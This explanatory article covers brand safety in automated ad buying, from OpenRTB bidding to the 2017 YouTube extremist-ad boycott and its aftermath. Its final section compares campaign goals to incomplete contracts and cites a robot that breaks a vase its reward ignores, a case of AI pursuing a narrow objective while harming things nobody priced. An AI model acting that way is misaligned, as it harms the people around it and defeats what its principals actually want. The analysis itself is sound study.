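# Brand safety crises in automated advertising since the 2017 YouTube boycott

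## How automated buying decides where an ad appears

In programmatic buying, software decides which advertising space to buy and at what price, one ad view at a time. It places ads on pages that the buyer never sees. In early 2017 The Times of London showed that automated buying had put the ads of large companies, charities and the British government beside extremist videos and websites, and hundreds of advertisers suspended their spending with Google. The industry treats this as a problem of brand safety, the practice of keeping ads away from content that no mainstream advertiser would want to fund or appear beside. An ad can reach such content without anyone involved in the sale making an unusual decision.

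### One impression, from the page to the payment

When a person opens an article on a news site, the page has an empty space at the top for an ad. The site's owner, the publisher, wants to sell an impression, which is one showing of one ad to that reader. The publisher's software sends the space to a supply-side platform, a company that lists space for many publishers, and the platform offers it on an ad exchange. According to *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022), the exchange combines the ad space from several such platforms and takes bids on each slot separately. This process is called real-time bidding because it happens while the page loads.

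The computers involved exchange messages in a common format called OpenRTB. IAB Tech Lab, a nonprofit consortium that writes technical standards for the industry, maintains the format. Its *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016) was the current version when the 2017 crisis began. The exchange sends a bid request to many bidders at once. The only required contents are an identifying number and a description of the space on sale, such as a banner. The request can also include the reader's device, location, year of birth, gender and interests, and an ID that lets a buyer recognise someone it has encountered before. The specification recommends including some details of the site, but it does not require the page's address, and a publisher may have the site's name replaced with an alias.

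Most of the bidders are demand-side platforms (DSPs), which bid on behalf of advertisers. Each DSP checks the request against the campaigns it is running and works out what this reader is worth to each of them. Suppose an insurer will pay $40 for a new customer, and its DSP estimates that showing the ad 20,000 times to people like this reader will produce one. Each impression is then worth $40 divided by 20,000, or a fifth of a cent. Since the trade quotes prices per thousand impressions (CPM), the DSP bids $2. There is no time for a person to look at the page first. Google's *OpenRTB Integration*, a guide for companies that bid on Google's exchange, gives a typical time limit of 80 to 1,000 milliseconds.

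The exchange compares the bids, picks a winner and sends it a win notice. The default in the 2016 specification was a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid, but exchanges could also run auctions in which winners paid their own bids. The bidder sends the ad's code either with its bid or in reply to the win notice, and then the ad loads. The bidder learns that it owes money from a separate billing notice, because a winning bidder's ad is not always shown. The bidder's pricing algorithms also use the win to adjust later bids.

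Payment runs back along the chain. The advertiser pays the DSP, usually through an agency, the DSP pays the exchange, and the exchange pays whoever holds the seller account named in the bid request. Intermediaries keep a fee or a margin. If the seller account belongs to a middleman, the middleman owes the next party, and so on until the page's owner gets what is left. The supply chain object, a later addition to the protocol, lists these parties in order. According to Google's guide, the first entry in a complete list represents the site's owner.

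The list is only as reliable as the accounts in it. A seller account typically belongs to an organisation, not a website, so a sports publisher with two sites can properly use one account for both. In an example from Vekaria and colleagues, that publisher lends the account to an unrelated, low-quality site for a share of the revenue. The bid request passes the basic checks, and bidders assume that the exchange has vetted the site. The industry calls this dark pooling. The researchers confirmed that misinformation websites were using 297 pools across 38 exchanges, and found ads from 55 reputable brands on such websites, including Nike, Microsoft and Harvard. The brands that answered their inquiries were generally unaware of this, although several were using a brand safety service.

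### How YouTube differs

On YouTube, Google does most of these jobs. It owns the site, stores the video, runs the auction for the ad space and sells that space through its own buying tools, Google Ads and Display & Video 360. It then shares the revenue with the video's uploader if it has admitted them to its revenue-sharing programme.

The uploader therefore has the role that a publisher has on the open web. But while a newspaper's site has editors and a reputation to protect, a YouTube channel may belong to one anonymous person, and no editor reads the script before the video goes up. The unit of placement is also smaller, a single video rather than a site. A buyer can roughly judge a site on the open web by its domain name, but on YouTube a cookery lesson and a terrorist group's recruitment film would share the same domain name.

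Having a single company in charge also changes who is responsible for a bad placement. On an ordinary website, the publisher, supply-side platform, exchange, DSP and agency share responsibility, and each can blame another. An advertiser can complain about a YouTube placement directly to Google, which sets the rules on which videos may earn money and keeps the record of where each ad ran.

### Who decides what

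An advertiser decides how much to spend, whom to reach and what result to pay for, such as a set number of views or new customers at no more than $40 each. Its agency turns those decisions into campaign settings, and the software picks the placements. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining brand safety*, describes a similar division for safety rules, in which the advertiser writes the policy, the agency's trading desk configures it, the DSP applies it, and outside vendors supply the judgments about individual pages. OpenRTB likewise distinguishes the "seat", the party that wants the impressions and usually owns the budget, from the "bidder", the system that competes for them on the seat's behalf.

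An advertiser using an automated system has what can be called goal-level control. It sets the objective, budget and audience, and the system makes the individual choices. Under the older way of buying, a company chose each placement itself, such as page 5 of a named newspaper or a slot in the break of a named television programme. It knew the paper or programme, and could book something else if it disliked what its ad would appear beside. A campaign had a few dozen bookings, so a person could consider every one.

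In programmatic buying, a $50,000 budget at a CPM (cost per thousand impressions) of $2 buys 25 million impressions, each sold in its own auction. An advertiser cannot approve these one by one, but it can set a rule for the software to apply to all of them and read a report afterwards.

Buyers can use automation and still choose which publishers they buy from. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main ways to obtain ad space, the open auction and a direct deal with a publisher. Many publishers use Google's ad-serving software to choose between an ad sold under a guaranteed deal and the winner of the auction. OpenRTB also has a field for deals that a buyer and a publisher have agreed in advance. A buyer who uses only such deals knows the sellers, though not necessarily the particular articles, but gives up much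 of the reach that made the auction attractive.

### Safety, suitability and two different complaints

When software picks the placements, someone has to specify which ones it should refuse. The industry has settled on two terms for this, and IAB's *Understanding Brand Safety & Brand Suitability in a Contemporary Media Landscape* (2020), a guide from the online advertising trade body, defines both. Brand safety concerns content that is inappropriate for any advertising and unfit to earn its publisher money. The guide's examples include hate speech against a protected group and material that glamorises illegal drugs. Brand suitability concerns lawful content that one advertiser would avoid and another might welcome.

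IAB illustrates the difference with two articles about alcohol, one on the drinks that get a person drunk fastest and another on wines to go with a Thanksgiving turkey. Both are fit for some advertising, but some companies would accept only the second. A cosmetics company may be happy to advertise beside dating advice in a fashion magazine, while a maker of family dinners would not. *Explaining brand suitability* (Rijo, 2026) describes how advertisers turn these preferences into settings by choosing a tolerated level of risk for each sensitive subject. An airline might refuse live footage of a crash but accept a feature on aviation safety, and choose the highest risk level for online piracy. Google's buying tools offer a coarser choice among three grades of content, called Maximum, Moderate and Limited since 2026. The strictest excludes even mainstream music videos with moderate profanity.

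Safety is supposed to be a minimum standard shared by all advertisers, while suitability is each advertiser's own preference. The line between them is less firm than the definitions make it sound, since somebody has to decide when an article about drugs starts to glamorise them. Two of the three co-chairs of the group behind IAB's guide, which draws this distinction, were marketing chiefs at DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, which sell tools for applying it.

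People complain about bad ad placements for two reasons, and those who are angry about one often cite the other. The first, adjacency, is that the ad appears beside something vile, which may make viewers think worse of the brand. IAB treats an ad's position as an implied endorsement of what surrounds it. The second, funding, is that the advertiser's money goes to whoever made the vile content. Rijo points out that a single purchase can cause both problems, which is probably why people confuse the two.

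An ad can appear beside unsuitable content, which is an adjacency problem, or send money to an unsuitable publisher, which is a funding problem, and either can happen without the other. An airline's ad beside a responsible newspaper's report of a plane crash is an adjacency problem, but hardly anyone would object to the newspaper being paid. An ad on a harmless recipe page owned by an extremist group looks fine to everyone who sees it but still sends the group money. On YouTube, Google could cut an uploader out of the revenue and leave the ad where it was, which would settle the complaint about funding but not the one about adjacency.

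Reputational damage and funding also differ in scale. A screenshot of one ad beside one terrorist video is enough to embarrass a company, though the ad may have earned the uploader a fraction of a cent. Funding becomes serious only in bulk. At $2 per thousand impressions, a million impressions bring in $2,000 before anyone takes a cut. A company that cares about its reputation will look for the placements most likely to end up in a newspaper, while one that cares where its money goes has to know who owns the accounts that receive it. Official definitions differ on whether brand safety includes funding. The Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry certification body, defines it as controls that protect brands from damage to consumer opinion and from lost returns on their spending, which leaves funding out. IAB's phrase about content unfit to earn its publisher money allows for it.

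### What the bid request leaves out

To respect an advertiser's limits, a DSP has to identify the kind of page it is bidding on within those few hundred milliseconds. The bidding protocol, OpenRTB, provides limited help. It began in November 2010 as a pilot among three DSPs and three supply-side platforms, first intended to standardize how they exchanged block lists. The block lists that remain in version 2.5 mostly let sellers reject buyers.

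| Field in OpenRTB 2.5 | What it carries | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| bcat | Categories of advertiser that the seller refuses | Publisher |
| badv | Web domains of particular advertisers that the seller refuses | Publisher |
| battr | Features of ads that the seller refuses | Publisher |
| adomain (in the bid) | The advertiser's domain, for checking against the block list | Publisher |
| page | The address of the page | Buyer |
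| cat, pagecat | Subject categories of the site and the page | Buyer |
| contentrating | A rating of the kind that film boards give | Buyer |
| qagmediarating | A media rating under industry quality guidelines | Buyer |

A newspaper can keep a rival's ads off its pages by including a line of text in the request, and the bidder can attach a sample image of the ad for the seller to inspect. The buyer has no equivalent way to screen the page. The fields that help the buyer are optional and supplied by the selling side, and the bidder must treat any missing field as "unknown". A subject category can identify a page as political, but it doesn't grade the page's risk.

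Exchanges do not have to use even the standard fields. Google's guide for bidders lists bcat as supported and badv as unsupported. In December 2024, a developer who had been filtering on the content labels in Google's older, private protocol asked where to find them in OpenRTB. A Google employee replied in Ngô (2024), *[Openrtb migration] alternative field for detected_content_label* that Google no longer filled in the old field and had decided not to extend OpenRTB to include it. The closest substitute was the content rating.

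OpenRTB 2.6, released in April 2022, added a way to declare which list of subject categories a request uses, but Rijo reports that there is still no standard field for a safety or suitability score. The protocol lets any exchange add its own fields. Google added the remaining battery charge and disk space of the reader's device in August 2025, and the device's memory and the page's scroll position in July 2026, according to its change log. The performance figures that Google sends with an impression cover click-through, visibility, video completion and session length. Google's *2026 Authorized Buyers releases archive* (2026) includes a September notice that its exchange would fill in the standard fields for the subject of a site and a page from 15 October.

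The DSP has to get a page's safety rating by another route. Verification vendors rate pages in advance and send the ratings to the DSP through private connections. The DSP does not bid when a rating falls outside the advertiser's limits.

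## The 2017 YouTube boycott

### What The Times found in February

On 9 February 2017 The Times of London reported on its front page that ads for well-known brands were running on extremist videos and websites. Its reporters opened the videos and pages, noted which ads appeared, and asked the advertisers, their agencies and Google to explain. In one case, they clicked on a YouTube video called "Beautiful Nasheed", which combined a song praising jihad with a picture of the Islamic State flag, and after a few seconds an ad appeared for the new Mercedes E-Class (The Times, 2017).

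An ad for Marie Curie, a hospice charity, ran on a video for Combat 18, a violent neo-Nazi group. The video showed an armed man in front of a burning swastika. An ad for Sony ran on an antisemitic video. Although the boycott was later named after YouTube, many of the ads were on other websites. The supermarket Waitrose and the V&A museum had ads on the site of Britain First, a far-right party, and ads for John Lewis, Disney and Dropbox ran on a site that hosted lectures by a convicted terrorist.

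The reporters could prove that an ad had run beside a video, but their method couldn't measure how often this happened. Software chooses ads based partly on the viewer's browsing history, so another person opening the same video might have seen a different ad.

The paper also reported that ads on such videos generally paid $5 to $8 per 1,000 clicks or views, with 55% of the revenue going to the uploader. In the trade press, *Brands accused of funding terror groups through online ads* (Travel Weekly and Oakes, 2017) gave the paper's figure as $7.60 per 1,000 views and described it as the uploader's own earnings. At that rate, the Islamic State video's 115,000 views would have earned the uploader about $870 if every view had carried an ad. If $7.60 was really the price before YouTube took its share, the uploader would have received about $480.

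Travel Weekly put the total for all the extremists at tens of thousands of pounds a month, while *Car companies among brands funding terror through online adverts* (2017), an article on a motoring site, put it at thousands. Some of the money never reached the uploaders. The revenue from one Combat 18 video went to the copyright holder of its soundtrack, a song with white-supremacist lyrics.

Google took a few days to a few weeks to approve an uploader for a share of the ad revenue, and it had apparently approved supporters of extremist groups. Google took down some of the videos that The Times showed it and promised to review the rest. It also said advertisers could choose not to appear against content they considered inappropriate.

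Some advertisers had already tried to control where their ads appeared. Mercedes told the motoring site that it used filters and lists of approved and forbidden sites. Jaguar Land Rover, whose ad had run beside the same Islamic State video, had lists of "clean" sites and paid for outside verification. It now stopped all its digital advertising in Britain. Honda's British arm said it had neither placed nor paid for the Honda ads. Thomson Reuters suspended part of its programmatic advertising, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters halts digital ads after 'funding terrorism' report* (2017). There was no general withdrawal by advertisers in February.

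The Times reported that two years earlier a newspaper had found ads for British brands on websites devoted to incest, bestiality and racism. An ad for Royal Ascot, the horse-racing event, appeared on a forum about sex with animals, apparently because the word "horse" came up so often there. The companies said they were horrified and removed their ads from those sites.

### Government ads and the British withdrawals

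In mid-March The Times published a second set of findings, reporting that publicly funded ads from government bodies were running on videos by people it called "rape apologists, anti-Semites and banned hate preachers" (quoted in Degun, 2017, *UK government, advertisers pull YouTube ads*). The advertisers affected included the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, and The Guardian, whose membership offer had appeared on a Britain First video.

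On Friday 17 March the government suspended its YouTube advertising and summoned Google executives to the Cabinet Office. According to Fortune's *British Government Halts YouTube Ads After Some Appear Next to Extremist Videos* (2017), the prime minister's spokesman said the government was waiting for reassurance that Google had the technical expertise to keep its ads out of the wrong places. The Guardian stopped all its advertising through Google until it received guarantees. Transport for London, Channel 4 and L'Oréal also withdrew from YouTube.

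Google had made its position more difficult that same week, when Peter Barron, one of its vice-presidents, appeared before a committee of MPs. He told them that a video narrated by the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke was "deeply offensive" but did not break YouTube's rules on hate speech, and would stay up. YouTube could defend hosting such a video on grounds of free expression, but would have found it much harder to defend running an ad on it.

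The largest single British withdrawal came from Havas UK, part of an international advertising group, which paused YouTube and Google display advertising for all its clients on 17 March. Its chief executive, Paul Frampton, said the agency had a duty of care to them. The Drum's *Havas Group UK halts YouTube and Google display ads* (2017) reported that Havas had asked Google to guarantee that it could classify videos and pages quickly enough and with the right filters, and that Google could not give that guarantee. The Algemeiner's *Major Global Ad Agency Pulls UK Clients From Google Websites*, citing The Times, reported that the agency spent about £175 million a year on digital advertising for 240 clients, about £35 million of it with Google. Havas kept buying search ads, so if the £35 million included search, the agency was withholding less than that.

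By Monday, Marks & Spencer, HSBC, RBS and McDonald's had also stopped ads, while Vodafone, Barclays and Tesco were reviewing their policies. Some of these decisions applied only to Britain.

### The apology and the measures of 21 March

On Monday 20 March, Matt Brittin, Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, apologised at an advertising conference in London to partners and advertisers whose ads might have appeared on controversial content. He promised simpler controls, safer default settings and faster enforcement. Britain was Google's largest market outside the United States, and Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017) put Google's revenue there at $7.8 billion in 2016, nearly 9% of the worldwide total.

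A day later, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, gave the details in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (Schindler, 2017). He announced changes to Google's policies, its controls for advertisers and its enforcement. Only some of these changes gave anyone a new decision to make.

| Measure | What changed | Who judges a particular video |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter policy on hateful and derogatory content | The standard a video or site must meet to carry ads | Google's software and reviewers, as before |
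| Safer default settings | What a campaign avoids if the advertiser does nothing | Google's software |
| Account-level exclusions | One list of barred sites and channels covers all of an advertiser's campaigns | The advertiser, for channels it can name |
| Finer controls on higher-risk content | The kinds of content an advertiser can refuse | Google, once the advertiser has chosen the kinds |
| More reviewers | How much questionable content Google can check | A Google employee or contractor, for the videos they review |
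| New route for complaints | How fast Google deals with a bad placement | Google, after the advertiser has found it |
| Video-level reports for all advertisers | What an advertiser can look up afterwards | The advertiser, after the ad has run |

The safer default probably affected the most campaigns, because it applied to every advertiser who had never opened the settings. But Google's systems still had to classify a video as objectionable before the default could exclude it, and advertisers could opt back in to a broader range of content.

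The exclusion lists did let advertisers make a decision, but only about channels they already knew were bad. A company that read about a Combat 18 channel in The Times could now exclude that channel from all its campaigns at once. Of the measures announced, hiring reviewers most clearly put people in charge of judging individual videos, and Schindler promised "significant numbers" of them without giving a figure. Even so, the announcement didn't require a person to approve a video before an ad ran on it. More than 400 hours of video arrived every minute, so such a requirement would have fundamentally changed how YouTube operated.

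Only the stricter policy took effect immediately. Schindler said the new controls would arrive over "the coming days and months" and the video-level reports some months later.

### The boycott reaches the United States

Advertisers continued to withdraw after the announcement. On 22 March the American telecoms company AT&T pulled its ads from everything Google sold except search, and its rival Verizon also suspended spending. Johnson & Johnson followed on 23 March because it was concerned that its ads "may have appeared" on channels with offensive videos, according to Fortune's *Johnson & Johnson Will Also Remove Ads on YouTube* (2017).

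The Wall Street Journal then contacted brands whose ads it had found on extremist content. PepsiCo, Walmart, Starbucks, Dish Network and JPMorgan Chase joined the boycott, and JPMorgan Chase was also reviewing the websites it advertised on. By the end of March the usual count was more than 250 advertisers. AdExchanger's *Rounding Up The Industry Coverage Of Google's Brand Safety Fiasco* used that figure but did not list the companies. Since Havas alone had 240 British clients, the total depends heavily on whether it includes them. The count also doesn't measure the money involved, because a company that left one country counts the same as one that left Google's display business everywhere.

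In early April Google added a filter for "dangerous and derogatory" content, which covered negative stereotypes about particular groups and Holocaust denial. It also gave in to an older demand from advertisers and let outside companies, including comScore and Integral Ad Science, monitor ads on YouTube and report on their safety. AdExchanger had quoted Wayne Gattinella, the head of DoubleVerify, complaining that Google did not allow DoubleVerify's blocking tags, the code it used on more than 600 other platforms to stop ads from appearing on questionable pages. The arrangement Bloomberg described in April provided for reporting but did not give advertisers a way to block an ad.

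Schindler told Bloomberg that Google had also moved its newest machine-learning models onto the problem. He said it had not done so earlier because the problem was "tiny" and resources were limited. In two weeks, the models and additional staff had marked five times as many videos unsafe for ads as before. Schindler did not think human reviewers could do most of this work, saying, "The problem cannot be solved by humans and it shouldn't be solved by humans."

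A list of forbidden words wouldn't work either, as Schindler showed with an example in an interview with the news site Recode, cited by WARC. Blocking every video that contained a particular racial slur would remove ads from a large share of rap and probably from many black activist groups. To catch only the hateful uses, software had to work out what the speaker meant.

### How common were these placements?

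Google maintained throughout that the problem was small. On 17 March it said that ads appeared against content that broke its policies in "a very small percentage of cases". Two weeks later, Schindler told Bloomberg that Google had found, in talks with large clients, that the videos in the recent press reports accounted for about one in every 100,000 ads shown.

If that figure is accurate, a $50,000 campaign of 25 million impressions would have about 250 land on such videos, at a total cost of 50 cents. Extremists would receive almost no money from it, but a newspaper could still publish a screenshot of any of the 250.

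Google's figure can be checked roughly against the estimates of what extremists earned. YouTube took in $8.15 billion from ads in 2017, a number its parent company first published in 2020. One one-thousandth of a percent of that is about $81,500, and a 55% share would have paid the uploaders about $3,700 a month, or £3,000 at the exchange rate of the time. That fits the lower press estimate of thousands of pounds a month but is well below the higher one of tens of thousands. The calculation assumes that ads on these videos sold at average prices, and it leaves out the extremist websites, which earned money separately.

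A more serious weakness is that the figure, as Bloomberg described it, covered only videos that journalists had flagged after looking through a tiny part of YouTube. It is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how often ads ran on extremist videos. Within two weeks, Google could mark five times as many videos as unsafe, which also suggests that the figure is a minimum. However, some of that increase came from Google's broader definition of offensive content, so it cannot be used to measure how many videos the old system had missed.

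Advertisers could not work out the rate of bad placements themselves. Many did not yet have reports on the individual videos that carried their ads, and Google had only just allowed outside companies to monitor brand safety on YouTube. Only Google, which sold the ads, could count the bad placements, and it published its figure without a method or underlying data. A marketing director who had seen a screenshot in The Times could not tell whether such placements were rare or common. It was therefore reasonable to stop advertising on YouTube until somebody provided evidence, even if the true rate was as low as Google said.

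Schindler compared Google to an airline, which cannot promise that a plane will never crash and can only reduce the error rate as far as possible. He told Bloomberg that asking for complete safety was "very, very, very unrealistic". This is a good answer to those who wanted a guarantee, including The Guardian, but a weaker one to those who wanted information. Airline passengers can rely on accident statistics that outsiders compile, and YouTube's advertisers had nothing similar in March 2017. Schindler told Recode that Google had had the problem "at scale, for a long time", and that the change was that somebody was "aggressively putting it onto the front page".

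Another defence of Google was that its critics had interests of their own. The Times belongs to News Corp, whose chief executive, Robert Thomson, often attacked Google, and newspapers compete with Google for advertising. Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research, said Google faced "a hostile industry of media owners in Europe" that would be happy to publicise its future failures. Advertising agencies had mixed interests too, since they bought from Google for clients and competed with it.

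The boycotters may also have had a commercial motive. Late March was shortly before the upfronts, when large advertisers negotiate a year's worth of television and online video advertising. Dan Salmon, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, told clients that his industry contacts thought advertisers were "legitimately concerned" but also saw an opportunity to gain bargaining power. Keith Weed, the marketing chief of Unilever, which kept advertising on YouTube, later said it was better to work through a problem with a partner than to walk away. He wondered how some brands could ever go back, since nobody could give them a complete guarantee.

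These motives help explain why hundreds of companies left within two weeks in March, when few had left in February. The placements were still real, and the outside verification that advertisers were bargaining for would have settled the argument about their scale. A Google representative told Recode that many other companies never left.

### What it cost Google

The first-quarter results of Alphabet, Google's parent company, showed no visible damage. Revenue was up 22% on a year earlier, and in Britain, where the boycott began, it rose 5% in dollars and 16% after adjusting for a weak pound. The quarter included only the boycott's first two weeks. On the earnings call in late April, an analyst asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the controversy had materially affected advertisers' YouTube budgets. Pichai replied that conversations with advertisers were "very, very positive".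 AdExchanger's *Alphabet Beats Earnings As Investors Question CEO About YouTube Brand Safety* observed that this did not directly answer the question.

The second quarter was a better test, because most of the withdrawals had happened in late March. Revenue rose 21%, and Alphabet's *2017 Q2 Earnings Transcript* (2017) credits a "strong contribution from YouTube". Alphabet (2018) reported revenue of $110.9 billion for 2017, up 23% from $90.3 billion in 2016. Fourth-quarter revenue grew 24%, compared with 22% a year earlier.

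Those totals could still hide a large loss at YouTube. In March AdExchanger had cited a forecast that the boycott would cost Google about $750 million, which is less than 1% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue but about 9% of YouTube's ad revenue that year. Alphabet (2020) disclosed YouTube's ad revenue for the first time, reporting $8.15 billion for 2017, the earliest year it covered, and $11.16 billion for 2018. Without a figure for 2016, nobody outside the company can calculate how fast YouTube's ad revenue grew in 2017 or how much faster it might have grown without the boycott.

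The effect was probably this small for two reasons. First, Havas and AT&T kept their search ads, and search brought in $69.8 billion in 2017, more than eight times as much as YouTube. Second, when an advertiser stops bidding in the auction, the next-highest bidder usually takes the impression at a somewhat lower price, so Google loses only the difference.

### When the advertisers came back

Johnson & Johnson was returning to YouTube in most of its major markets by early April, about two weeks after it left. Other advertisers took longer, and the data on them conflict. The ad-tracking firm MediaRadar found that half the advertisers on Google Preferred, a package of YouTube's most-viewed channels, were absent in May, though Tubefilter (2017) reported a strong recovery in June. Marketing Dive put the peak loss at 5% of YouTube's top North American advertisers, a different group from those on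 Google Preferred.

MediaRadar also listed Walmart, AT&T and Verizon among the boycotting brands that were advertising on YouTube again in June. But Walmart told the trade magazine Ad Age that it was still boycotting YouTube, Verizon's return was not reported until August, and AT&T did not announce its own until 2019. The tracking may have been wrong, or someone may have been buying ads for those brands that their head offices did not count as a return.

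In November 2017 several major advertisers suspended campaigns again, this time over videos that exploited children (Morris, 2017, *Major Advertisers Flee YouTube Over Videos Exploiting Children*). The measures taken in March had not prevented a second crisis within the year. In December Google's president for the Americas, Allan Thygesen, nonetheless said that most of the advertisers who had paused their campaigns were back, though he conceded to Axios (2017) that some high-end brands remained cautious. This is broadly consistent with MediaRadar's figures, reported by Business Insider, which show that 82% of the 50 largest spenders on YouTube in early 2017 were buying ads there again in early 2018. Some of the other nine may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the boycott.

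AT&T kept its ads off YouTube for 22 months. Before returning in January 2019, it ran three dummy campaigns that imitated its ad buying but showed Google's own ads, to make sure they did not appear on videos the company would have refused. Dang (2019), in *AT&T ads returning to YouTube, two years after pulling back over content*, reported that AT&T saw a "near-zero possibility" of a bad placement. The company credited Google's increased human review and better software. Its chief brand officer, Fiona Carter, said "we needed to have our hands on the wheel", so AT&T continued to review every quarter which topics it would accept.

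## Why a campaign goal did not rule out extremist placements

A campaign's goal does not make bidding software avoid neo-Nazi videos. In 2017, advertisers asked for sales, clicks or views at a low price, and ads on those videos could produce them, though no advertiser had asked for such placements. AT&T therefore had to experiment to find out where its ads would run.

### What the bidder maximises

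Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google, write the bidder's task as a formula. For each impression *j* on offer, the software predicts a value *v*, such as the chance that the ad will lead to a sale, and faces a price *p*. It sets *x* to 1 for the impressions it buys and to 0 for the rest. With a budget of *B*, its task is to

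$$\text{maximise } \sum_j v_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j p_j x_j \le B$$

In words, it buys as many predicted sales as the money allows. Many campaigns add a second limit, a maximum average cost per sale.

In a second-price auction, the best strategy is to multiply each impression's predicted value by a single number and bid the result. The software lowers that number when the campaign is spending too fast and raises it when money is left over. At any given moment, the number is the same for every impression, so two impressions with the same predicted value get the same bid, whatever is on the page.

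The formula has no term for the page's content. The page can still affect the bid indirectly, because the prediction may use the site's name or subject as a clue to whether its visitors buy things. If viewers of extremist videos rarely bought cars, a car maker's software would bid less for them, just as it would for viewers of cartoons.

The survey describes campaigns that aim for sales, but the same formula applies to simpler goals. If an advertiser pays for video views, *v* is the chance that someone watches the ad. If the advertiser only wants as many impressions as possible, *v* is 1 everywhere and the software buys the cheapest ones.

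Adding a limit on content would be easy mathematically. The advertiser would fix *x* at zero for every impression on a forbidden page, which is what an exclusion list does. The hard part is identifying those impressions before the auction ends.

### A worked example

Suppose a retailer wants to reach a man who reads a newspaper's website at breakfast and watches an extremist video in the evening. A thousand ad impressions cost £5 on the news page and £1 on the video. Because he is the same man in both places, the ad-buying software predicts the same 0.1% chance of a sale from each impression, or one sale per thousand. With £1,000 to spend on people like him, the retailer would get 200 sales from the news page or 1,000 from the video, so the software buys ads on the video.

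Somebody has to put a price on the harm to change that choice. If the retailer adds a charge for each thousand impressions on extremist content, the video costs £1 plus the charge, and the software chooses the news page only if the charge is above £4. Without the charge, a weaker response from the video's viewers might not change the result. Even if they were only a quarter as likely to buy, a sale there would cost £4 and the software would still choose the video. A bigger budget would not help either, because the software would buy the video's impressions first and spend what was left on the news page.

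A charge of £4 per thousand impressions is only 0.4p each time the ad appears, but whether it is justified depends on the expected harm. Suppose that one in every ten million impressions on extremist videos leads to a newspaper story, and that the story costs the retailer £1 million in lost business. The expected harm is 10p per impression, or £100 per thousand, and the retailer should avoid the placement. If the story costs only £10,000, the expected harm is £1 per thousand, and buying the placement makes sense on purely financial grounds.

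Advertisers had no good figures for this calculation. At a hearing recorded in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), MPs asked whether anyone had measured how a bad placement affected a company's success. Bethan Crockett, who was responsible for brand safety in Europe at the media-buying group GroupM, said she had seen no industry-wide study. She said several global brands were worried about their reputations but had not quantified the damage. Researchers have since tried to measure it in experiments.

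### Indifference, price and blindness

If the two pages cost the same, the software is equally likely to choose either, so a campaign's ads run on bad pages roughly in proportion to those pages' share of the available impressions. If one available impression in 100,000 is on an extremist video, about one in 100,000 of the campaign's ads will run on one.

Ads that follow people around the web are a clear example. An MP asked Crockett how a reputable clothing shop's ad could end up on a jihadist site. She explained that the shop puts a cookie, a small identifying file, in the browser of everyone who looks at its products. It shares those cookies with an advertising network, which shows the shop's ad wherever it next finds the same browser. If the shopper visits a jihadist site, the ad can appear there without anyone at the shop or the network choosing that site.

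A buyer who does not care which site carries an ad will prefer the cheaper one. Phil Smith, the head of ISBA, which represents British advertisers, told the same hearing that a buyer would rather reach a given person on a very low-quality site than on The Guardian's, because the low-quality site was cheaper. Tim Elkington of the trade body IAB UK replied that a loyal Guardian reader may respond better to an ad there than to the same ad on a clickbait site, so higher-quality sites should produce better results. In research with the pollster YouGov, 75% of people had said they would not trust ads on a fake news site.

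Both can be right, since the outcome depends on which difference is larger. In the worked example, the software would select the news page only if its readers were more than five times as likely to buy. Elkington also pointed out that less than 10% of British digital advertising went through open exchanges, where a buyer might not know the site. Smith answered that the previous Saturday he had found ads for two of his members, within five minutes, on sites they would not have liked.

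The best evidence on price comes from a US study, the Association of National Advertisers' *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), which examined $123 million of spending by 21 advertisers. "Made for advertising" sites, which use clickbait to draw people to pages crowded with ads, took 21% of the impressions but only 15% of the money. An impression on these sites cost about a third less than one elsewhere, so software that seeks the lowest cost per sale will choose such a site whenever its visitors are more than two-thirds as likely to buy as visitors elsewhere.

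That does not prove that extremist content was cheap. When ANA completed the study later that year, it found no correlation between the price of ad space and its quality, according to Adweek's *Only One-Third of Every Programmatic Dollar Reaches End-User, ANA Report Finds* (2023). The prices The Times reported for ads on extremist videos don't suggest a discount either. Indifference to content is probably a better explanation for the YouTube placements in 2017. Price may have mattered more afterwards, because each advertiser that excludes a video leaves fewer bidders, so the rest can buy ad space on it for less.

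The software failed to learn from its mistakes because its data does not capture the harm, and more data of the same kind would not reveal it. The prediction models are trained on what people do after seeing an ad, mainly whether they click or buy. Someone who sees a Mercedes ad on an Islamic State video and thinks worse of Mercedes does neither, so the data does not distinguish that person from someone who ignored the ad. A newspaper story about the placement damages the brand among people who never saw the video, so nothing in the data connects their lost business to that ad.

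An advertiser can use an exclusion list to block extremist placements that the campaign goal doesn't penalize, or add a large enough charge to offset any price advantage they have. But the campaign's own results don't show what is on a page, so the information behind the list or the charge has to come from elsewhere. Somebody has to look at the page, or train software on the judgments of people who have looked at such pages.

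### The goal as an incomplete contract

Economists and legal scholars studied a similar problem long before online auctions existed. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the goal a designer gives an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts have gaps because the people drafting them fail to foresee some situations, decide that others aren't worth the effort of covering, and omit terms that no court could check. Sometimes they leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that goals for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that this is routine and largely unavoidable.

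"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" illustrates the consequences of an incomplete reward with a robot that is rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover vases would still walk around it. The worker knows that breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed, and treats those expectations as implied terms of the contract.

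A junior media buyer told to find the cheapest readers would not book space in a neo-Nazi newsletter, and no employer would think to forbid it. Bidding software applies only the criteria it is given, so it could buy such a placement unless someone had excluded it.

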